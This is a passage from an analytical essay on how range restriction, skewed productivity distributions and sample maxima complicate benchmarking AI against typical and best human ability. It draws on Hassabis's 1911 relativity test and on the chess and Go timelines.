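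Studies that start from famous people have the same difficulty, because fame depends on many traits. *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* (Wai and Brown, 2021) traces this work back to Roe's early retrospective studies of scientists in different fields. It also describes a recent analysis of the scientists and thinkers on *Time* magazine's annual lists of the 100 most influential people. Between 60 and 80 percent had attended highly selective schools, whose usual test scores suggest ability in roughly the top 1 percent. High ability seems common among eminent people, though this evidence comes from their schools' scores rather than their own. It also doesn't show whether the ablest of them achieved the most.

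### The dispute over correcting for selection

Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the population correlation from a selected group. The version on the Personality Project's *rangeCorrection* page amounts to

*ρ* = *rU* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*U*²)

where *U* is 1/*s*. A correlation of 0.18 in the top 1 percent becomes 0.5 again. However, the correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 people in the group, the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.02 to 0.36. After correction it runs from about −0.05 to 0.78, which covers almost every plausible answer.

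The formula can also fail when its assumption about selection is wrong. For the graduate students admitted on ability and persistence, it would raise the correlation only from 0.09 to 0.12, although the true correlation is 0.5. Le and Schmidt (2006) note that this correction, the most widely used, is appropriate only when people are selected on the test score itself, which is rare.

Personnel psychologists have argued over how much this matters for hiring. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) concluded that their field, including their own earlier work, had greatly overestimated how well hiring methods predict job performance. Most studies report how much scores vary among employees but not among applicants. Researchers who pooled these studies usually calculated a correction from the few that reported both and applied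 it to all of them.

Sackett and colleagues argue that those few studies are unrepresentative. In those studies, applicants took the test, and some employers then used the scores to decide whom to hire. In many other studies, the people tested were existing employees, whom employers had usually chosen another way, such as by interview. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test, *s* falls to 0.60 and *U* is 1.67. If the employer hires half of them by another method that correlates at 0.5 with the test, *s* is still about 0.92 and *U* is only 1.09. The highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between different hiring methods were about 0.5.

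For an observed correlation of 0.25, a *U* of 1.67 gives a corrected value of 0.40, and a *U* of 1.09 gives 0.27. Across hiring methods, Sackett and colleagues lowered the average estimates by 0.10 to 0.20. Most of the methods that had ranked high still did, but structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, now ranked first. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues used the new estimates to reconsider how employers should combine hiring methods.

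*To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects that most of the new estimates are basically uncorrected and that they assume most of the pooled studies tested existing employees. Other critics say that the new figure for general mental ability doesn't account for differences in job complexity. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower estimates but questioned using corrected correlations for hiring at all.

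Sackett and colleagues make a strong case against applying one correction to every study. But leaving out the correction also requires an assumption about how employers hired. As the graduate programme shows, selection can hide most of a real effect without narrowing test scores much, if the selectors relied on other traits that also lead to success. Few studies record enough about hiring to rule this out, so the size of the right correction is often a matter of judgement.

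### Ability differences within the top 1 percent

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by testing people in childhood, before universities and employers select them, and following them for decades. The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes the study's five groups, which have more than 5,000 members. One group consists of graduate students. Most members of the other four joined at 12 or 13, and most took the SAT, an American university entrance exam designed for students four or five years older.

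The test must be hard enough to distinguish the able from the exceptionally able. Most of these children score near the maximum on ordinary school tests, so the two groups look alike. The SAT separates them at age 12, but not by the end of secondary school, when most of them score near its maximum too.

Among participants who scored at least 500 on the mathematical or verbal part (roughly the top 1 in 200), 30 percent had a doctorate 20 years later. Among those who scored at least 700 (about the top 1 in 10,000), 50 percent did. Lubinski and Benbow put the rate in the general US population at 1 percent, counting law and medical degrees as doctorates.

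The groups with different cut-offs joined in different years, so changes over time could explain part of this gap. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow addressed this in 2005 by comparing the highest and lowest quarters within each of the first two groups. The lowest quarter had averaged 455 on the mathematical SAT and the highest 620, and everyone was in the top 1 percent for their age. More than 20 years later, the highest quarter had done better on a set of demanding outcomes that included doctorates, patents, income and tenure at a top-50 US university.

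In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) report a similar comparison of more than 2,300 participants, using their combined mathematical and verbal scores. More than 25 years later, the highest-scoring quarter had higher rates of doctorates, scientific or literary publications, patents and incomes in the top 5 percent. Wai and Brown also cite Ferriman Robertson and colleagues (2010), who found that ability and creative achievement remained positively and linearly related within exceptionally talented groups.

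*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* tested whether high scores help only by getting people into good universities. It covered 1,586 people who had been in the top 1 percent of ability as adolescents, and compared them only with others who had the same highest degree. Whether that degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, people with higher SAT scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication.

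*Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, by Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, compared 380 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13 with 586 students from top-ranked US graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. By their mid-thirties, the two groups were similarly successful at getting positions at leading universities. Patents were more common among the graduate students (26.6 percent against 14.5 percent), which is unsurprising because they had all chosen technical fields, while some of the other group had qualified on verbal scores alone. People selected by one short test at age 12 were about as successful as those selected by elite departments in their twenties.

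Even among people in the top 1 in 10,000 for ability, most do not produce exceptional work. *Who rises to the top* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 of them to age 38. Lubinski and Benbow later reported that 15 percent held a patent and 11.3 percent had tenure at a college or university. The Vanderbilt Kennedy Center reports lower rates, 9 and 7.5 percent, for 259 equally high scorers identified by Duke University. Both patent rates are far above the rate for American adults, which is about 1 percent, but ability was clearly not enough by itself.

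The study is also limited as evidence about the ceiling. More able children may have had better schools and more encouragement, so the differences between quarters don't isolate the effect of ability. Wai and Brown note that participants who had more scientific and technical opportunities before university later had more scientific achievements, even after the researchers partly controlled for mathematical ability. Patents and tenured posts are also far more common than discoveries like general relativity. One participant won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, but a single case cannot show how much ability matters at that level.

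A single score also leaves out the pattern of a person's abilities. People who excel in different fields seem to differ in this pattern as well as in their overall level. Of 563 participants who had taken spatial tests as well as the SAT, 160 had a patent or a refereed publication by age 48. Their mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 percent of the variation in the type of work they produced, and spatial scores added another 7.5 percentage points. People with patents tended to be stronger in spatial than in verbal ability, while those who published in the humanities or social sciences showed the opposite pattern.

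### The threshold hypothesis for creativity

Many psychologists have suspected that ability stops mattering above some level. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) name MacKinnon, Renzulli and Gardner among those who suggested this. In 2005, 79 academic administrators and scientists signed a letter in *Science* saying there was little evidence that people with the very highest test scores had more successful scientific careers. Lubinski and Benbow replied that their results falsified this idea. A similar threshold theory of creativity, which many scholars trace to psychologist J. P. Guilford, holds that intelligence and creativity rise together only up to a point, often put at an IQ of 120.

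Wai and Brown find little consistent support for a threshold. Jauk and colleagues (2013) and Welter and colleagues both reported one, but their samples were relatively small. Studies that find a threshold also disagree on where it lies. Several larger studies and reviews found none, and even Guilford could not confirm the idea.

The correlations in this field are modest even before range restriction. One meta-analysis that Wai and Brown describe found a correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and tests of divergent thinking, which ask people to come up with many original ideas. Another found 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement, which was mostly self-reported on a questionnaire. If 0.16 is the correlation in the population, the formula gives 0.05 for the top 1 percent. A researcher would need about 3,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small,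 so a small study of very intelligent people would usually miss it.

Some researchers make the weaker claim that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for creative achievement. They point out that people who scored below average as children seldom achieve much creatively, and that many high scorers don't either. An ordinary correlation produces much the same pattern without any threshold. At a correlation of 0.5, only about one in 15 of the top 1 percent of achievers would have below-average ability, and most people with very high ability would not be in that group.

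The broadest evidence on thresholds comes from four representative groups totaling 48,558 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Ability in youth was positively related to most later outcomes in education, work, health and social life, and nearly all departures from a straight-line relationship were too small to matter in practice. But only about 500 of these people would be in the top 1 percent, so the precocious-youth study is more informative about the extremes.

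### A plateau among top earners

Strong evidence for a plateau comes from a Swedish study, *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) reversed the usual question by asking how able high earners are. They compared 59,387 men's scores on a compulsory military test at 18 or 19 with their earnings between 35 and 45. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. According to Fortune (2023), Keuschnigg and colleagues thought family resources or luck were more likely than ability to explain extreme success.

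If ability and earnings correlated at about 0.38, we would expect the top 1 percent of earners to average one standard deviation above the mean in ability, as they do. But at that correlation, men at the 90th percentile of earnings would average only about half a standard deviation above the mean, so ability should have kept rising between there and the top.

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) used Finnish military tests and earnings at the same ages, with complete records for 336,000 men. The curve relating ability to earnings resembled the Swedish one for most of the range but became steeper near the top. Men at the 80th percentile of earnings averaged about the 60th percentile of ability, those at the 90th averaged about the 68th, and the top 1 percent of earners averaged about the 80th.

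Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö then compared more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes their finding that the curve was steepest at the top in both countries. Almost none of the top earners had the lowest scores, although some high scorers earned very little.

Nobody has established why Sweden differs. Terviö suggests that tax systems may lead top earners to report business income as capital income, or that future top earners in Sweden may have put less effort into the test, but calls the difference a mystery. The University of Amsterdam (2023), where Thijs Bol worked, noted that the Swedish results might not extend to other countries, women or other kinds of ability. Two larger datasets point the other way, so the Swedish plateau is weak evidence for a general limit on the value of ability.

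Even a real plateau would not show that more ability stops raising pay. Suppose pay depends on ability plus luck, and luck is occasionally enormous, as when a small company's shares multiply a thousandfold. Most people with the highest incomes would then owe them to luck, and their average ability would be unremarkable. But an extra point of ability would still add as much to expected pay at the top of the ability range as anywhere else, so the average ability of top earners does not measure how much ability raises pay.

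### Why the best performers are seldom the highest scorers

The same reasoning applies to achievement in general. If achievement and ability correlate at 0.5 and both follow the normal curve, someone four standard deviations above average in achievement is expected to be only two above average in ability (0.5 × 4), which is an IQ of 130. About 95 percent of people at that level of achievement would have IQs between 105 and 155, and only about 1 percent would be at least four standard deviations above average in ability.

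This happens because moderately high ability is much more common than extremely high ability. About one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average, compared with one in 32,000 at four, so the first group is about 700 times larger. Some people in it have an exceptional combination of the other influences on achievement, such as drive, training, opportunity and luck. Someone four standard deviations above average in achievement is expected to be about 3.5 standard deviations above average in these other influences combined. In a population of a million, the chance that the greatest achiever is also the highest scorer is less than 1 percent.

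In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman began a study of gifted children. He tested Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both later won Nobel Prizes, but the boys scored too low for the study. Lubinski and Benbow blame the test, which was highly verbal, and believe a mathematical test would have identified them. They may be right, but even a better test would miss some people like them, because test scores correlate imperfectly with later achievement.

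These calculations depend on the normal curve. If output in a field is heavy-tailed, with extreme values far more common than under that curve, the best performers' ability could be even less exceptional than calculated.

### Tests validated only on experts

Developers who use experts to validate a test for a capability threshold can make two opposite mistakes. Suppose a developer wants a written biology test that shows whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. It gives the test to 24 virologists, as many experts as *TasteVal* used, and compares their scores with their success in the laboratory. If the true correlation in the population is 0.5 and the virologists resemble a group from the top 1 percent, the correlation among them is about 0.18. In a sample of 24, the measured correlation would usually fall between about −0.24 and 0.54.

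The developer could easily find a correlation near zero between the virologists' scores and their success, and drop the test as useless. But the scores may fail to predict success because the virologists all know enough biology. A novice lacks that knowledge, and a model may supply it.

The test could also look sufficient when it is not. Virologists have all learned to handle samples, notice contamination and repeat a failed experiment. If they differ little in these skills, written knowledge might explain most of the differences in their success, and the test might correlate at 0.8 with laboratory results. A model could then get the highest score without being able to guide anyone through the practical work. Nobody selected the model for the skills that all the virologists have, so the developer has to test those separately.

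Testing people from beginner to expert makes the first mistake less likely. The group should include people at intermediate levels, because almost any measure, even age, separates first-year students from professors. The developer should also report how widely scores vary in the group, since a correlation is hard to interpret without knowing this.

The choice between test scores and achievements matters even more for the ceiling standard. The highest human score on a reasoning test is probably well above the scores of most people who have made great discoveries. A trigger set at that score could fire too late, when a system could already reason as well as most of those people. It could also fire for a system that reasons extremely well but lacks something else discovery requires, such as the ability to pursue one problem for years.

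## Exceptional achievement and the statistics of the best performer

IQ scores follow the normal curve because psychologists scale them that way. They rank people by how well they did on the test, then assign 100 to the middle of the ranking, 115 to the 84th percentile and 130 to the 98th. An IQ score therefore shows how rare a performance is, but not how much more someone with an IQ of 160 can do than someone with an IQ of 130.

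Researchers can count papers, patents and prizes without any such scaling, and the counts are usually distributed quite differently, with most people having few or none and a small number having a great many. The ceiling standard refers to what the best human minds have achieved, so it depends on the upper end of these lopsided distributions, where data are scarcest.

### Lotka's count

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* from 1907 to 1916, and the contributions of physicists listed in a chronology of their field. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that he found about 60 percent of contributors had made only one contribution, and the number with *n* contributions was about 1/*n*² of the number with one. For every 100 people with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one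 with ten.

This pattern is a power law, in which multiplying the level of output by a fixed number always divides the number of people by a fixed number. Lotka's exponent of 2 applies to people with exactly *n* papers. The share with at least *n* papers falls more slowly, roughly as 1/*n*. About 6 percent of contributors would have at least ten papers, and about 0.6 percent at least a hundred. If output followed a normal curve, almost no one would be that far from the average.

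### Shockley's eight steps

William Shockley, one of the two future Nobel laureates whom Terman's test had missed, published an explanation for such differences in 1957. He collected figures on papers and patents from Bell Laboratories, other research laboratories and university departments. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* reports that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones, who were also the most numerous. Output was approximately log-normal, which means its logarithm roughly followed a normal curve.

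Shockley suggested that a researcher has to clear a series of hurdles to publish a paper. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* lists eight:

- thinking of a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- deciding when to stop and write it up
- writing adequately
- profiting from criticism
- submitting the paper to a journal
- persisting with any changes the journal wants

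If publishing a paper requires clearing eight hurdles, a researcher's rate of publication is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each one. Someone who is 50 percent better than average at every step produces 1.5⁸, or about 25.6, times as much as the average researcher. Someone 10 percent better at every step produces about twice as much. Small advantages become large because they multiply; if they only added up, being 50 percent better at every step would raise output by 50 percent.

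Multiplication also explains the log-normal shape. The logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, and a sum of many separate influences tends towards a normal curve.

The positive correlations between abilities that produce a g factor would further widen the gap between typical and exceptional researchers. Suppose people's ability at each of the eight steps has a standard deviation of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, or about 20 percent. If the abilities are uncorrelated, someone two standard deviations above average in overall output produces about three times as much as the median researcher. If every pair correlates at 0.5, someone equally far above average produces about 11 times as much.

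A single weakness can cancel many strengths. A researcher who is 50 percent better than average at seven steps but only a twentieth as good as average at the eighth has an output of 1.5⁷ × 0.05, or about 0.85 times the average. If a colleague of average ability takes over the eighth step, output rises to about 17 times the average. Readers of the blog post made a similar point about collaborators.

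An AI system with uneven abilities could similarly discover little on its own because it cannot recognise a worthwhile result, then discover a great deal once a person picks out the worthwhile results for it. A developer who looked only at the finished discoveries the system made alone would get little warning of the increase.

Shockley's data do not show that there are exactly eight steps, or that multiplication is the right explanation. Zener (1970) fitted the same data very well with three factors, which he interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. He also noted that Shockley's samples were too small to distinguish decisively between his own formula, a log-normal curve and a power law.

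Success may also lead to more success, because a researcher with a well-known paper finds it easier to get funding, students and readers for the next one. Price showed in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* that this kind of process can produce Lotka's pattern. Two equally able researchers could then have very different careers because one had an early success. To the extent that this happens, a researcher with 25 times the average output has much less than 25 times the average ability, and an AI system could match that researcher's ability long before it matched their output.

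### The dispute over the tail

In *The Best and the Rest*, O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012) argued that individual performance generally follows a power law. They analysed 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They measured researchers' performance by counting their articles in the five leading journals of each of 54 fields over nine and a half years.

| Group | Measure | Number a normal curve predicts | Actual number |
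|---|---|---|---|
| 25,006 agricultural researchers | Ten or more articles | 35 | 460 |
| 3,313 Grammy nominees | More than ten nominations | 5 | 64 |
| 8,976 members of the US House of Representatives | More than 13 terms | 13 | 173 |

These figures are strong evidence against a normal curve but weaker evidence for a power law. The agricultural researchers averaged 1.91 articles with a standard deviation of 2.54, so a normal curve would imply that more than a fifth of them published a negative number of articles. Almost any lopsided curve would fit better. The power law fit better than the normal curve in all 54 academic fields, but O'Boyle and Aguinis did not test it against a log-normal curve.

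In *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2014), Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied that much of the skew came from the measures used. They set out seven requirements for a fair measure. For example, it should reflect what workers do, combine several behaviours, cover a limited period, compare people in similar jobs and include the full range of performers. Counting articles in leading journals fails the last requirement because it leaves out every researcher who has none. The normal curve fitted better when measures came closer to meeting the seven requirements.

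This is a good objection to a claim about how well people work, but it matters less for a safety threshold because harm depends on results. Two security researchers may work equally carefully, but if only one of them finds a flaw in software that runs on a billion devices, the consequences are very different.

Aguinis revised his earlier conclusion in the 2017 paper *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, in which he, Joo and Bradley compared seven curves on 229 samples covering about 625,000 people. They chose a curve with an exponential tail for 75 percent of the samples. Such a curve has many more high performers than a normal curve, but their number falls faster at the far end than under a pure power law. The researchers think this pattern arises when some people steadily accumulate output faster than others, without the runaway feedback that produces a log-normal curve.

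The figure of 75 percent depends heavily on three tie-breaking rules, applied in turn. After the first two, an exponential tail had been selected in 32 percent of the samples and another curve in 10 percent, while 58 percent remained undecided. The third rule, which favoured curves that can take fewer shapes, settled most of these. In agriculture, for example, the data could not distinguish a log-normal curve from a power law with an exponential cut-off, and under the third rule the second was selected.

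Results differed even between neighbouring fields. Mathematics fitted a log-normal distribution, physics a pure power law, and computer science a power law with a cut-off. Among eight samples of bank tellers, by contrast, four were normal, two fitted a flexible curve that can be symmetrical, and two were inconclusive. A teller can serve only the customers who come in, which limits how far the best can outperform the rest. No single curve describes all human performance, and the shape of the tail is still unsettled for scientific research, where the ceiling standard matters most.

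### Luck and a stable individual factor

The person with the greatest achievement may also have been lucky. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), studied thousands of scientific careers and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

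Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write, and every paper draws its impact from the same distribution. The model failed because scientists with one very successful paper also tended to have more citations for their other papers. They then gave each scientist a constant factor, *Q*:

*impact* = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is the potential of a project, which varies by luck in the same way for everyone, and *Q* is the scientist's ability to turn that potential into impact. On a logarithmic scale, the variance was 0.93 for *p* and 0.21 for *Q*. The stable factor, *Q*, therefore accounted for only 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or about 18 percent, of the variation in impact between individual papers.

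Luck averages out over a career. The typical scientist in the model writes about 28 papers. Among scientists who write that many, *Q* would account for about 85 percent of the variation in average impact, but less than half of the variation in the impact of their best paper. A single great discovery is therefore a much poorer guide to ability than a long record. *Q* also reflects more than ability, since citations depend partly on a scientist's institution and reputation.

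Under this model, an AI system could also reach the ceiling by making more attempts. Doubling the number of papers from 28 to 56 would raise the expected impact of the best one by only about 30 percent, which is why Sinatra and colleagues concluded that productivity alone does little for a human scientist. A hundred times as many papers would make the best one about four times as influential, the same gain as having a *Q* more than three standard deviations above average. No person can write 2,800 papers of normal quality, but thousands of copies of an AI system might. The gain would be smaller if the copies tended to choose similar projects.

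### Prodigies and adult champions

The people who seem most exceptional when young usually don't become the best performers as adults. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. According to the blogger aritang, the evidence comes from 19 datasets with 34,839 adult world-class performers. The review's abstract, reproduced in *Science Study on Top Performers* (Farrelly, 2025), concludes that exceptional young performers and adult world-class performers are largely separate groups.

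The young stars improved quickly and practised one discipline intensively, while the adult champions improved more gradually and had practised several. According to a passage in The Common Reader's *High performers are late bloomers*, people at the highest levels who eventually performed better had, on average, performed worse early on. Mozart, one of Hassabis's examples of the highest human ability, was an exception.

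These findings do not contradict the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, in which children with higher test scores later achieved more. That study tested reasoning ability and followed all the children over time, while Güllich and colleagues looked at performance within a discipline and concentrated on people who reached the top. If academies admit some people for early success and others for later promise, selection could produce some of the negative relationship, as it did between ability and persistence in the graduate programme example.

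Whatever the cause, a developer who tested teenage competition winners to find the upper limit of human mathematical ability would mostly be testing the wrong people.

### The best of a thousand and the best of eight billion

The ceiling standard depends on the best performer's score, which tends to rise with the number of people in the group. If ability follows a normal curve, the best of 1,000 randomly chosen people is expected to be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 149. The best of a million is expected to be 4.9 standard deviations above average (an IQ of 173), and the best of eight billion 6.4 (an IQ of 196).

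Doubling the world's population would raise the expected maximum by only about 0.1 standard deviations. Including the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would raise it to about 6.8 standard deviations above the mean. It matters more whether the maximum is taken over one profession or all of humanity. If only a million people ever learn enough physics to do original work, the best physicist is the best of a million. As more people get an education, the best physicist will get better, even if human brains stay the same.

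Skewed distributions make the maximum much less certain. The table gives the best performer's output as a multiple of the median person's under three distributions. The best performer has an even chance of exceeding each figure. The log-normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1 on a natural logarithmic scale. Under the power law, the share of people above a given level is inversely proportional to the square of that level.

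| Curve | Best of 1,000 | Best of a million | Best of eight billion | Effect of doubling eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 20 | 33 | Adds 1 |
| Log-normal | 25 | 125 | 590 | Multiplies by 1.1 |
| Power law | 27 | 850 | 76,000 | Multiplies by 1.4 |

The log-normal curve and the power law predict almost the same best performer in a group of 1,000 people, but their predictions for the whole world differ by a factor of about 130. A researcher who could study only 1,000 people would struggle to tell which curve was right, much as Zener did with Shockley's data, and would have no sound basis for estimating the human ceiling.

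The best performer's output also depends on the exponent. If the share of people whose output exceeds *n* fell as 1/*n*, as Lotka's figures imply, doubling the population would double the best performer's output.

No author can write 76,000 times as many papers as the median author, because time is limited. Limits of this kind probably explain many of the cut-offs that Joo and colleagues found. But the value of an idea has no such obvious limit. For example, nobody knows how many ordinary physics papers would equal the single theory of general relativity in value.

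### Why the best score is a poor threshold

A developer could avoid guessing about the tail by testing a sample of people and using the highest score. Burnell and colleagues were wary of this because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

In 95 percent of random samples of 1,000 people, the highest IQ would be between about 140 and 161. Two regulators who each used the highest score in such a sample as a ceiling could therefore set ceilings 20 points apart. The 99th percentile would usually be between about 131 and 138, a range a third as wide.

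These ranges assume that scores follow a normal curve even at the top. When statisticians don't know the shape of the curve, they often estimate uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data, a method called bootstrapping. It works badly for a maximum. With 1,000 people, about 63 percent of the new samples would include the original top scorer and so have the same maximum. None could have a higher one, so the method gives no information about how well an untested person might do.

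Luck also inflates the top score. On a test where 90 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences, the best of 1,000 people might score 149 but would average only about 144 if they took equivalent tests again. An AI system that had to beat the original score would be held to a standard about five points above that person's usual performance.

IQ tests cannot measure the ceiling of human ability either. The fourth edition of the Wechsler adult test has a maximum score of 160, and its publisher based the scale on results from 2,200 people. A sample that size has only about a 7 percent chance of including anyone whose true level is above 160, although a normal curve implies about 250,000 such people worldwide. The 196 calculated for the best of eight billion therefore expresses rarity, and no test can assign that score to anyone.

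Burnell and colleagues accept that any practical sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability. If a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, they would examine it more closely before drawing conclusions. A regulator could replace the maximum with a percentile of a named population, such as the 99th percentile of working virologists. A percentile is easier to measure than the maximum, but it is no longer the ceiling standard.

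### The 1911 test as a measurement

Hassabis's proposal uses a historical feat as the threshold, rather than a sample of people. The system must arrive at general relativity from knowledge available up to 1911. This threshold has several weaknesses as a measurement.

Hassabis chose the feat in hindsight. In 1911 nobody knew that a new theory of gravity would be among the great discoveries of the decade, or even that the problem was ready to be solved. An examiner who asks the system for a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity has already done the first of Shockley's eight steps, thinking of a good problem. If the examiner asks only for an important discovery, the system could make a different one and fail the test.

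The difficulty also depends on the cut-off date. Einstein had the central idea in 1907, when he realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. In September 1911 he published a paper predicting that gravity bends light. A library that runs to the end of 1911 contains his papers on both ideas, so the system would start with part of Einstein's own work. By 1913 he and Grossmann had published most of the mathematical framework, although their equations were still wrong. Moving the cut-off two years later would make the test much easier. The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture on the theory in the summer of 1915 and arrived at closely related equations that November.

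There is also no useful success rate for comparable humans. At least three other physicists, Max Abraham, Gunnar Nordström and Gustav Mie, published their own theories of gravity between 1912 and 1914, and none found general relativity. Counting Einstein as one success in four attempts gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to 81 percent, which is almost uninformative. The estimate is also biased upward, because Hassabis picked the problem after someone had solved it.

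The number of attempts the system gets matters just as much. A system with a one in 1,000 chance of success per attempt has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. It would also produce about 999 wrong theories. Finding the right one among them would be easy for an examiner who already knows the answer, but not for a physicist in 1911.

Later knowledge could leak into the training data. A scanned book from 1905 may come with a preface from 1955, and library records contain wrong dates. If a developer collected 100 million documents and misdated one in 10,000, the collection would include 10,000 documents from after the cut-off, some of which could describe curved spacetime. Developers also usually train a model to answer questions by giving it examples of good answers. If modern people or models wrote those examples, the examples could contain modern ideas.

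A team based mainly at the University of Zurich has already built language models with historical cut-offs. The models, called Ranke-4B, have four billion parameters each and were trained from scratch on dated historical text. The earliest cut-off is 1913, which is too late for Hassabis's test. The team trained each model on about 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words), while developers of modern models use trillions. The project shows that such models can be built, but a small model's failure to discover relativity would be little evidence of what the same methods could do with more text.

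Despite these weaknesses, the test has an important advantage over ordinary benchmarks. If the training data contains nothing from after the cut-off, the model cannot repeat an answer it has read, so a correct theory would be strong evidence of discovery.

The result would also be unusually easy to check. Astronomers already knew in 1911 that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity accounts for this difference, so the system could test its own theory without later knowledge. Examiners would not have to argue about whether the idea was original or valuable, which they would have to do for a symphony in the style of Mozart.

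Hassabis also offers the test as a sufficient sign of AGI, so a system that fails it could still meet his definition. The test would be a flawed safety trigger, because a system could be dangerous in many ways without being able to reinvent general relativity.

A developer could correct several of these faults by testing the same model on many discoveries. Without further training, a model with a clean 1911 cut-off could also try to discover Alfred Wegener's 1912 theory of continental drift, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, and the quantum mechanics of the 1920s. If it solved 25 of 50 such problems, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate would be about 36 to 64 percent, which is far more informative than a single pass or failure.

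The list should include discoveries that several people made independently, because these give a rough idea of how many capable humans could have made them. It should also include questions that led nowhere, such as the search for the mechanical properties of the ether, the substance many physicists once thought carried light. This would make it easy to distinguish a system that announced a discovery for every question from one that could recognise a worthwhile result.

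## When AI passes the typical human and the best human

How much warning a typical-human threshold gives depends on how long AI takes to get from typical human ability to the best human ability. If that takes 30 years, a regulator can set the threshold slightly wrong and still have decades to prepare. If it takes one year, the threshold gives almost no warning, and it hardly matters whether the regulator picks it or a best-human threshold. People were arguing about the length of this interval well before AI was near either threshold.

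### Is the human range narrow?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences) that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they deal only with other humans. The everyday scale runs from a "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a much longer one, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the low end. He pointed out that Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ at most by minor genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain is much further from both.

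The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If he and Yudkowsky are right, developers who have built a system as capable as a dull person need little further work to build one more capable than Einstein. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

AI Impacts distinguishes how much better one mind performs than another from how much more engineering the better one takes to build, two things often confused in this dispute. Similar brains can perform differently. Runners' bodies have nearly identical designs, but the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

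Large differences in performance don't prove that the engineering distance is large, either. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and if some of them impair thinking, people will vary in ability no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but an engineer learns little from this about how to improve a working one. AI Impacts therefore concludes that human variation alone is weak evidence about the pace of AI. The time machines have taken to cross the human range is more direct evidence.

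### From beginner to champion

Chess has the longest record. Under its Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much. A beginner is rated about 800 and an average player about 1,500, and the highest human rating ever is 2,882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first complete chess program to 1957 and puts its rating at about 800. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not establish a higher rating. The program Rybka reached 2,902 in 2006, above the best human rating at the time and about 49 years after the first program played at beginner level.

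The starting date is uncertain because it comes from a published graph that gives no source. The length of the gap also depends on the starting level. If ratings had risen at a steady rate, programs would have passed the average player in about 1973, making the gap 33 years instead of 49. The longer figure is more suitable when the reference population is all adults, because most adults play no better than beginners.

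In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to the level of the best human. Programs were better than human beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match in May 2017. Three games are a small sample, but in October a newer version won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace reasons that if the May version could win even 11 percent of its games against Ke, the October version would win more than half.

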